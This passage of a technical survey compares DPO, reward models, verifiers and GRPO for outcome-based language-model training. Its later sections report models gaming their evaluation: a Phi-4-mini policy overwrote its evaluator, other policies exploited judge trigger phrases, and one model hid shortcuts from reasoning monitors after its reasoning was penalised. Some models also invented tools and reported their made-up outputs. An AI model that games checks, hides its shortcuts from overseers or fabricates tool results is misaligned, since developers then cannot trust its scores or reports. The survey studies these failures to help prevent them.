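Here Δ is the chosen answer's log-ratio to the reference model minus the rejected answer's, and λ is 100. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient drops below a half as soon as Δ is positive. With the extra term, the weight drops below a half only once Δ exceeds 100, so these pairs keep influencing the policy for much longer.

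The training set had 45,000 pairs, including some with false answers written for the purpose. The table gives the share of answers with noticeable factual errors for the five models on which the researchers also tried swapping alone:

| Model | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
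| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO increased errors in four of these models, and in five of the seven in the full study. The methods in the two middle columns use the same loss and differ only in which answer counts as chosen, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the labels. Swapping the labels reduced errors in every case, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Changing the loss usually reduced them more.

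GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect its own quirks. But F-DPO also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with fixed answers. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The study doesn't report how many pairs were swapped, and some of the original labels came from models, so it doesn't show how often people prefer a false answer. F-DPO is also not strictly outcome-ranked, because its judge had no reference text to check against.

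### What people notice without being asked

The best argument for human labels is that people can object to something nobody thought to measure. An answer to the prime-number problem that ends in 77 passes the verifier even if it insults the reader or includes pages of irrelevant text. A labeller would reject it without needing a rule against either. People can also see when an answer does what a request literally says but misses its purpose, or when a correct set of instructions would get somebody hurt. Many requests have no measurable outcome z, so preferences for them have to come from human judgement or a model's imitation of it.

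People can judge some of these qualities quite reliably. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the person and 0.69 on how well it helped them see their situation differently, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The samples were small, so both figures are uncertain. LLM judges came fairly close to the experts' average ratings, but checking this required the experts' ratings.

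In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when training rewards only one quality. They used DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs ranked by how well the answers followed instructions, on pairs ranked by the share of claims that retrieved documents supported, or on both. The model itself judged how well the answers followed instructions, in place of human labellers.

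| Training | AlpacaEval wins against the instruction-ranked model | True / false claims per biography | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Ranked by instruction following | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Ranked by facts | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% |
| Both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 44.9% |

After training on answers ranked by facts alone, the model followed instructions no worse than it had at the start, but much less well than after training on answers ranked by instruction following. Ranking by instruction following made answers on AlpacaEval 64% longer and hurt factuality, adding an average of 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to each biography.

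Training on both kinds of pair avoided most of the conflict, but it first required deciding which prompts call for a factual answer, a distinction human labellers make without being told to. Lin and colleagues had the model pick out these prompts, which excluded requests for fiction, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. When they instead ranked answers to every prompt by factual accuracy, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

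Accurately labeled pairs can still make a model less accurate. In a pilot with a smaller Llama 2, training on the model's own biographies, ranked by accuracy, raised the share of true claims from 37.9% to 41.6%. When the chosen answers were instead more accurate biographies written with the help of retrieved documents, the share fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, probably because the model learned to write about facts it didn't know.

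Newer work has found the same trade-off, though its size varies. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B scored lower for helpfulness with F-DPO than with ordinary DPO (8.0 versus 8.2 out of 10) and gave twice the share of inadequate answers (6% versus 3%). The other six models did about as well with F-DPO or better. The trade-off was larger for the summarisers that Ye and colleagues trained on two factual metrics, which won fewer than half of their comparisons with RLHF. F-DPO may reduce helpfulness so little because it corrects general preference pairs instead of replacing them.

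### What a reward model supplies

A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons and can then score any answer to any prompt. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning relied on this because its prompts had no labels. A verifier can also score any number of new answers, but only for prompts that come with a known solution or tests. Replacing a reward model with a verifier therefore reduces the range of prompts that can be used for training. A reward model also gives graded scores, so it can rank two wrong solutions that would both simply fail a pass/fail check.

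A learned model can be useful even when real outcomes are available. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, study outcomes that are themselves human reactions, such as readers' ratings of a text. They estimate how well a policy's texts would do by adding two averages:

- over texts with ratings: w · (rating − predicted rating)
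- over new texts without ratings: w · predicted rating

The weight w is the text's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the source that supplied it. The first average corrects the learned model's errors, and the second extends the estimate to texts nobody has rated. If readers received texts at random with known probabilities, the estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the predictions are, and good predictions make it less noisy.

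Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose what they read. Readers who like hate speech seek it out and rate it highly, so a model trained on their ratings might learn that hateful text pleases everyone.

### How a policy exploits a reward model

Reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong. The standard measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The experiments used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

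Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score was roughly

best of n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

"Best of n" means sampling n answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The constants a and b are fitted to each setup. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed larger gains.

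Shapira and colleagues derive which traits spread. Let g be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. For the optimal RLHF policy,

E_π\*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

A trait becomes more common if it correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives those answers one extra point but otherwise scores all answers the same. With β = 0.1, the share of these answers rises to more than 99.9%, just as it did for right answers worth one point in the earlier example, because a mistaken point affects the policy in the same way as a deserved one.

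To see how often reward models make this mistake, the researchers scored 64 answers that endorsed a false belief and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy, while on the rest it reduced sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that stronger optimisation against the reward model behind Claude 2 also increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

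One proposed remedy is to measure quality with more than one number. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that splits each comparison into three parts. Training puts the parts on a common scale before adding them, so that none can dominate, and shifts the weights if one part starts to grow out of control. On AlpacaEval 2, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons after correction for length, against 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model and 40.3% for DPO, and it gave shorter answers. The same kind of reward model did worse than an ordinary one when combined with two older training methods, so the gain depended on how training used the three parts.

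### The reward model inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that with DPO, IPO and a related method, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, often before training had gone through the data once. This is probably due to the coverage gap described earlier, since the loss is computed only on answers in the pairs.

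The implicit reward scores any answer, so researchers can test it like an ordinary reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two after training on the same preferences. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data the implicit reward was about 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the implicit reward relying more on the particular tokens in an answer, which makes it less reliable when answers are reworded.

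A developer who relies on human labels needs new ones to check whether the implicit reward has gone wrong on new answers. With a verifier, the developer can sample fresh answers at any point in training, score them and turn the mistakes into new pairs. This may partly explain why resampling helped so much in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. DPO on pairs collected once loses this advantage because it uses the verifier only at the start.

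### What the metric's designer has to supply

| Removed | What goes with it | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Disagreement, pay per label, and a taste for agreeable, confident or long answers | A correct standard, since a consistent metric repeats its mistakes |
| Human comparisons | Judgement of tone, relevance and harm | A separate measure for each, or some pairs that people or an LLM judge have ranked |
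| Human comparisons | A sense of when a standard applies | A rule for which prompts to score |
| Human comparisons | The ability to reject an answer that meets only the letter of the task | Checks for shortcuts, thought of in advance |
| Reward model | Learned errors that the policy can exploit | A check that is hard to pass without succeeding |
| Reward model | Scores on prompts without labels | A solution, tests or another source of outcomes for every training prompt |
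| Reward model | Graded scores | A rule for partial success, if it matters |
| Reward model | Scores for the policy's new answers during training | Fresh samples, scored again by the metric |

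## When a high score does not mean a good answer

Replacing people with an outcome metric works only as well as the metric tracks the task. The two can come apart in four ways:

- The metric accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more.
- The metric rejects a right answer. If the key contains "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a checker that compares text finds no match.
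- The metric accepts a right answer that came from bad reasoning. A model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice question and write an argument to fit.
- The answer satisfies the measure but misses its purpose. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model for factual accuracy, an early version answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

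A more accurate checker would prevent wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but it wouldn't catch answers that pass despite bad reasoning or that miss the task's purpose, because it isn't designed to test for either.

### How often verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, most of them about reinforcement learning. At least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are right, but these checkers accept only 86–93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of right answers. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, although every answer was mathematically identical to the key.

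Tests of code tend to accept wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. LLM verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers. On Math500, one LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

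Tests are less reliable when a language model writes them. For *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), the same model wrote millions of programs and ten tests for each. A model trained on 500,000 programs that passed all their tests solved 83.1% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. A model trained on a random selection solved 82.9%, and one trained on programs that failed every test solved 80.0%. Ahmad and colleagues attribute many of the failures to incorrect tests or programs that ran out of time. Their filter also removed whole problems from the training data, so the results don't show how well such tests would rank two programs for the same problem.

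### From verifier errors to wrong pairs

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and the LLM verifier above scores 1,000 of its answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 right answers | 419 | 81 |
| 500 wrong answers | 168 | 332 |

Of the 587 accepted answers, 29% are wrong, and of the 413 rejected ones, 20% are right. Pairing a random accepted answer with a random rejected one ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 57% of pairs (0.71 × 0.80) and reverses that order in 6% (0.29 × 0.20). In the remaining 37%, both answers are right or both are wrong.

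The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives the following shares of pairs, if the error rates stay the same:

| Verifier | Model's accuracy | Right over wrong | Wrong over right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 5% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Rule-based | 50% | 90.6% | 0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Rule-based | 95% | 33.6% | 0% | 66.4% | 0% |
| LLM | 5% | 11.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 87.3% |
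| LLM | 50% | 57.4% | 5.6% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| LLM | 95% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 80.6% | 0.4% |

Reversed pairs, which rank the worse answer higher, are rare even with a poor verifier. Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong are much more common, and they can make up most of the data on very hard or very easy problems. The error rates of real verifiers also vary with problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter.

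Let u be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and v the share of right answers that it rejects. Take one right and one wrong answer and score them independently. The verifier puts them in the correct order with probability (1 − u)(1 − v) and reverses them with probability uv. The difference between the two is

(1 − u)(1 − v) − uv = 1 − u − v

Correctly ordered pairs therefore outnumber reversed ones whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1, however often the model is right. Gupta and Joshi call 1 minus this sum (1 − u − v) the verifier's J. It plays the same role in reinforcement learning, where random errors slow learning as J shrinks and theory predicts no learning when J is zero.

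The LLM verifier has a J of 0.50 and ranks pairs correctly about ten times as often as it reverses them. At that ratio, the DPO loss is lowest when the right answer's implicit reward exceeds the wrong answer's by log 10.2, or about 2.3. Random errors therefore give DPO a finite target for this margin, which it would not have with a perfect verifier.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

When scoring errors are random, pairs of two wrong answers do limited harm because neither kind of wrong answer is consistently preferred. The harm is no longer limited if the wrong answers that get accepted have something in common. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it happens than on whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

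Their evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on Math500, versus 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance varies by model. Egashira and colleagues instead made a verifier accept any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy on their arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the word worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

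Such a trigger can arise without anyone planting it. One LLM judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and a policy trained with it as the reward signal ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

Rejecting right answers is usually less harmful than accepting wrong ones, because it removes useful examples without rewarding wrong answers. But a model can also learn to avoid the rejections. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model started answering in Chinese. In DPO data, this kind of error produces pairs of right answers in different formats, and training on them teaches the model to use the format that the checker recognises.

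Mistakes in the answer key affect pairs differently. If the key for a problem is arbitrarily wrong, probably none of the model's answers will match it, so the problem gives no pair. The key does damage when it contains a mistake that the model also tends to make, because the mistaken answers then become the chosen ones. Zhu and colleagues, whose work is also in Gupta and Joshi's review, tested such keys in reinforcement learning by taking them from the model's own errors. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

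### Programs that pass without solving the task

Code gives a policy more ways to cheat, since a program can sometimes change the tests that check it. Wu and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini by reinforcement learning in a setting where it could overwrite the evaluator. Its early attempts to do so failed and it stopped trying for a while, but it later succeeded. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and actually solved 1.2% of the programming problems.

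Models can also learn to cheat from training data. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models to imitate solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real success rate collapsed. Removing the cheating solutions beforehand prevented this. If DPO is run before reinforcement learning, even a few chosen answers that cheat might make the model more likely to cheat later. But the experiment used imitation, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be with DPO.

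Training on a weak test suite doesn't always teach the policy to exploit it. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the original MBPP tests, the training reward was about 8 points too high, but accuracy on held-out tests barely changed. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the policy did not learn a general way to produce them.

Training on a narrow metric can also change behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025) links learning to exploit rewards with wider misalignment. Side effects can appear even when the model doesn't cheat. In *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a model trained by GRPO on school mathematics got better at mathematics but also became more likely to invent tools, for instance making up a function that tells the time and reporting its output. The answer key didn't cover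 tool use, so training didn't penalise this.

The effect was much larger when Yin and colleagues rewarded a model for using tools correctly. The rate at which it invented tools when it had none rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. Almost all of the rise depended on having the model reason before acting, since the same training without reasoning raised the rate only to 41.4%. They then ran DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer was to acknowledge a missing tool or to use an available one. This lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on the tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

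### Accurate facts that don't answer the question

Models can improve a factual score by leaving details out, as the summarisers trained on factual metrics did. Chen and colleagues studied other effects of training models for factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. They measured precision with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each against web search results.

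For DPO, ten answers were sampled for each question, and the two with the largest gap in precision became the preference pair. The gap had to exceed 10 percentage points. The lengths of the two answers could differ by at most about 10%, a limit meant to keep DPO from simply teaching the model to write less.

The GRPO experiments also tested adding two rewards to precision. One grows with the number of correct claims. The other is a fixed bonus for answers that a Llama model judges better than the starting model's, and is meant to catch irrelevant answers. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged each model's answers against the starting model's.

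| Training | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitating the most precise of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO, ranked by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
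| GRPO, all three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Imitation made the answers less detailed. DPO did not, so the length limit seems to have worked, but DPO's answers lost most of the comparisons for overall quality. Two answers of equal length can differ in how well they address the question, and the pair filters did not measure this. Rewarding detail in GRPO made the problem worse, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance bonus fixed this but slightly reduced precision.

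Chen and colleagues compare DPO's win rate of 37.8% with GRPO's 54.4%, but the GRPO run also had the relevance reward. With precision as the only reward, GRPO's win rate was 43.5%. About two thirds of the gap therefore comes from the extra reward rather than the training method. They didn't try DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer also had to be relevant.

The final scores came from the original version of VeriScore and from GPT-4o, while training used a faster version of VeriScore and a small Llama judge. This gives some protection against a model that scores well only with the judges used in training. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers because they considered it too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer.

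### Predicting a model without using the explanation

Metrics for explanations can fail in a similar way. A common test measures whether an explanation helps somebody predict what a model will do, and researchers increasingly use a language model, called a simulator, in place of a person. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) checked whether simulators rely on the explanations. The models being explained were text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography.

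The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them. A simulator that always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. Yet simulators given only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors just by attempting the task. Adding explanations usually improved the scores only slightly.

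Explanations of different quality could also get the same score. One classifier had to distinguish dentists from physicians and surgeons. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods scored 71.2%.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator can't solve the task directly, rewards a different shortcut, as Poché and colleagues found. They tested an "explanation" that only matched each label to its real class. It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every other concept-based explanation.

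The study tested simulators of up to 15 billion parameters that didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently. It also didn't train a model to write explanations. But if a developer ranked explanations by such a score, an explanation that gives away the label would be the chosen one, and DPO would push the model to write more like it.

### What changes when the pairs are fixed

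In reinforcement learning, a bad answer that passes the verifier earns a reward, so the next update makes similar answers more likely, and these earn rewards too. DPO on pairs collected once avoids this cycle, because an exploit that isn't in the data earns no reward.

If an exploit is the preferred answer in a pair, DPO will still make it more likely. But the developer can look for exploits before training starts, when there is time for slower checks. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues had to write a version that takes less than five seconds before they could use it in online training. The original would be fast enough for a fixed set of pairs.

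The drawback is that no pair marks a new kind of bad answer as rejected, which is the coverage gap described earlier. Resampling solves this but again pushes the model to exploit the verifier.

Suppose that on a group of hard problems, 1% of answers are right, 1% are wrong but always pass the verifier, and 98% are wrong and fail. Also suppose that each round of DPO multiplies the ratio of accepted to rejected answers by ten.

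| | Right | Fools the verifier | Fails | Chance that eight samples include an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 98% | 8% |
| After round 1 | 8% | 8% | 83% | 51% |
| After round 2 | 34% | 34% | 33% | 96% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 48% | 5% | over 99% |

The exploit is rare enough to overlook in the first set of samples. After two rounds, it is as common as the right answer because the verifier passes both, and the measured pass rate has risen from 2% to 67%.

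This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment. Chen and colleagues' run and the summaries that Ye and colleagues ranked by factual consistency provide good evidence that DPO with an incomplete metric leads to worse answers overall. The sudden collapses onto a trigger that Gupta and Joshi describe all come from reinforcement learning. The calculation suggests that several rounds of DPO could also produce them, but a single round on a fixed dataset seems less likely to.

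### Random labels as a control

Any developer can use the control that Turtel and colleagues ran on their forecasts, which repeats the training with randomly ordered pairs.

In reinforcement learning, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without the random-reward control, the whole 29.1-point gain would have seemed to come from the verifier. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before, because it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

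DPO should be less prone to this in theory, because randomly ordered pairs act like ties and don't push the policy in either direction. A clear gain from random pairs would suggest that something other than the metric caused it. But comparing against random pairs can't show whether the metric measures the right thing. For example, training on pairs ranked by factual precision would improve precision more than training on random pairs, even if the answers no longer addressed the question.

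### A second metric kept out of training

Testing the trained model with a metric that wasn't used to rank the pairs can reveal such a drift, as GPT-4o's comparisons did for Chen and colleagues. The second metric has to fail in different ways from the first. Adding more LLM judges helps less than it might seem, because their mistakes overlap. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading judges together carry about as much information as two independent ones. For code, an extra set of hidden tests is better than another LLM judge, and for factual answers people can check a small sample.

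The second metric also becomes less useful once training responds to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which often reveals that the model is taking a shortcut. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to this reasoning.

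Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

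The penalty had removed the evidence of the behaviour without stopping it. A developer might cause the same problem in DPO by rejecting every answer whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, since an answer that uses the shortcut without mentioning it would then be preferred. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that written reasoning is an incomplete record even without a penalty.

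A trusted metric that takes a lot of resources to run can help more if it is used during training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed verifier and a correct one. Using the correct one every ten steps made a permanent plateau temporary, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Auditing the pairs

Reading a sample of pairs before training is a safeguard particularly well suited to DPO. If 2% of the chosen answers exploit the verifier, a random sample of 150 pairs has a 95% chance of containing at least one exploit. If only 0.2% do, the sample needs about 1,500 pairs for the same chance.

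People also miss errors, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted about 30% of wrong programs even before training. If auditors miss the same share of exploits, their chance of catching at least one in a sample of 150 pairs falls from 95% to 88%. They will catch more if they start with prompts where only one of eight answers was accepted, because wrong acceptances are concentrated in problems the model rarely solves.

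Software can help find faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 programs per task to find the tests most likely to accept wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances. For the wrong answer keys in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, only rechecking the keys worked. Correcting the training for the known error rate failed because that method relies on errors being random.

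A more accurate verifier can improve the model less than its accuracy suggests. One trained verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the final model by only 0.8 points. Patching known exploits also has limits. Li and colleagues trained judges to resist the phrases that had fooled them, and wrong acceptances during reinforcement learning fell from an average of 655 to 42 per run. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the patched judges between 9% and 31% of the time. A developer who resamples answers between rounds of DPO therefore has to audit the new pairs, including for exploits that the first audit seemed to have removed.

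## DPO and reinforcement learning on the same outcomes

Using the same prompts and verifier for both methods allows a direct comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning. In most recent studies, the reinforcement learning method is GRPO, which was used to train DeepSeek R1.

### How GRPO works

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. In place of PPO's value model, it uses the average score of a group of answers:

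1. Sample K answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each answer with the verifier, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Compute each answer's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the advantage.
5. Sample new answers from the updated policy and repeat.

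Some versions make several updates from the same samples and clip each update, so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by, say, 20% in the intended direction. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty. The derivation below leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

Suppose m of the K answers pass and n fail. The average score is m/K and the standard deviation is √(mn)/K. A pass therefore has the advantage

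(1 − m/K) / ( √(mn)/K ) = √(n/m)

and a fail has −√(m/n). Let g be the gradient of an answer's log-probability, with ḡ₊ its average over the passes and ḡ₋ its average over the fails. The update averages advantage times gradient over the group:

(1/K) · ( m·√(n/m)·ḡ₊ − n·√(m/n)·ḡ₋ ) = ( √(mn)/K ) · ( ḡ₊ − ḡ₋ )

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) both write GRPO in this form. The difference ḡ₊ − ḡ₋ equals the average of g₊ − g₋ over all mn pairs of a pass and a fail. DPO uses the same pairwise differences, and each pair contributes β·σ(−d)·(g₊ − g₋), where d is the pass's implicit reward minus the fail's. A group in which every answer passes or every answer fails gives neither method a training signal.

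The methods do differ in how much each prompt counts. The table shows the size of the update for a group of eight, relative to a group that splits evenly. The DPO rows are for the start of training, when every pair has the same weight.

| Method | 1 or 7 passes | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
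| DPO, every pass–fail pair | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |

GRPO without the division is called Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that the standard deviation alone sets these sizes, and that a third variant, DAPO, discards the groups in which it is zero. A DPO developer makes the same kind of decision when choosing how many pairs to keep. Keeping every pair weights prompts exactly as Dr. GRPO does, while keeping one pair per prompt gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems.

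### A group of eight

Suppose a model tries to solve an equation eight times, four by method A and four by method B. Three of the A answers and two of the B answers are right. With five right answers and three wrong ones, the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.29.

Of the 15 pass–fail pairs, six have a right answer that uses A and a wrong one that uses B, two have the reverse, and seven have the same method in both answers. If training can change only how often the model chooses each method, as in the earlier example of two methods, the seven same-method pairs have no effect and the other eight favour A by six to two.

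The table shows how hard each method pushes the policy towards A, using this one group and all its pairs. It leaves out DPO's overall factor of β, which doesn't affect the direction.

| A's lead over B in implicit reward | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 1.1 | +0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.13 | −0.07 |

At the start the two methods agree almost exactly. DPO then pushes less and less on the six pairs that the model already ranks correctly and more on the two it ranks wrongly. These effects balance at a lead of 1.1, which is log 3, because A's odds of success in this group are three times B's. Beyond that point DPO pushes back towards B, while GRPO keeps pushing towards A. Without a KL penalty, GRPO would continue until the model always chose A.

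### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO succeeds because of the contrast between passes and fails. The usual explanation is that a large group gives an accurate estimate of the expected reward. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt have much in common, so their gradients tend to be correlated, and subtracting one from the other removes some of the noise. If the subtracted gradient is given the best possible weight, a correlation of 0.6 would leave 64% of the variance.

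If the contrast between passing and failing answers is what matters, two answers per prompt should be enough. When exactly one passes, its advantage is +1 and the other's is −1. Otherwise, both advantages are zero. Wu and colleagues compared groups of two with groups of 16, training on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on Math500.

| Model and training problems | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours of training, 2 / 16 |
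|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B, MATH | 31.8% | 69.3% | 70.2% | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen, 7B, MATH | 47.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5B, MATH | 65.1% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 31.8% | 68.8% | 70.7% | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen, 7B, DAPO-Math | 47.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 3.6 / 17.7 |

Over five benchmarks, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance with an eighth of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time.

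Small groups work because the noise in an update depends on the total number of answers in the batch, and a developer can fill the batch with more prompts. The average advantages are also correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a passing answer gets +1 only when its partner fails, so its average advantage is 1 − p. A failing answer's average advantage is −p. These averages equal each answer's score minus the true success rate, so on average two-answer GRPO is equivalent to GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

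Hard problems are a more serious worry. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of two answers contains both a pass and a fail 10% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 56% of the time. Wu and colleagues reply that the total number of answers is what matters, and eight groups of two would indeed include at least one with both a pass and a fail 55% of the time. But their main runs didn't make up for the smaller groups by generating more answers. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, the DeepSeek model trained with groups of two solved 47% of the problems within 32 attempts, compared with 56% for groups of 16. The 7B Qwen model trained on MATH did better with groups of two, 39% against 34%, so the differences may be noise given how few problems there are.

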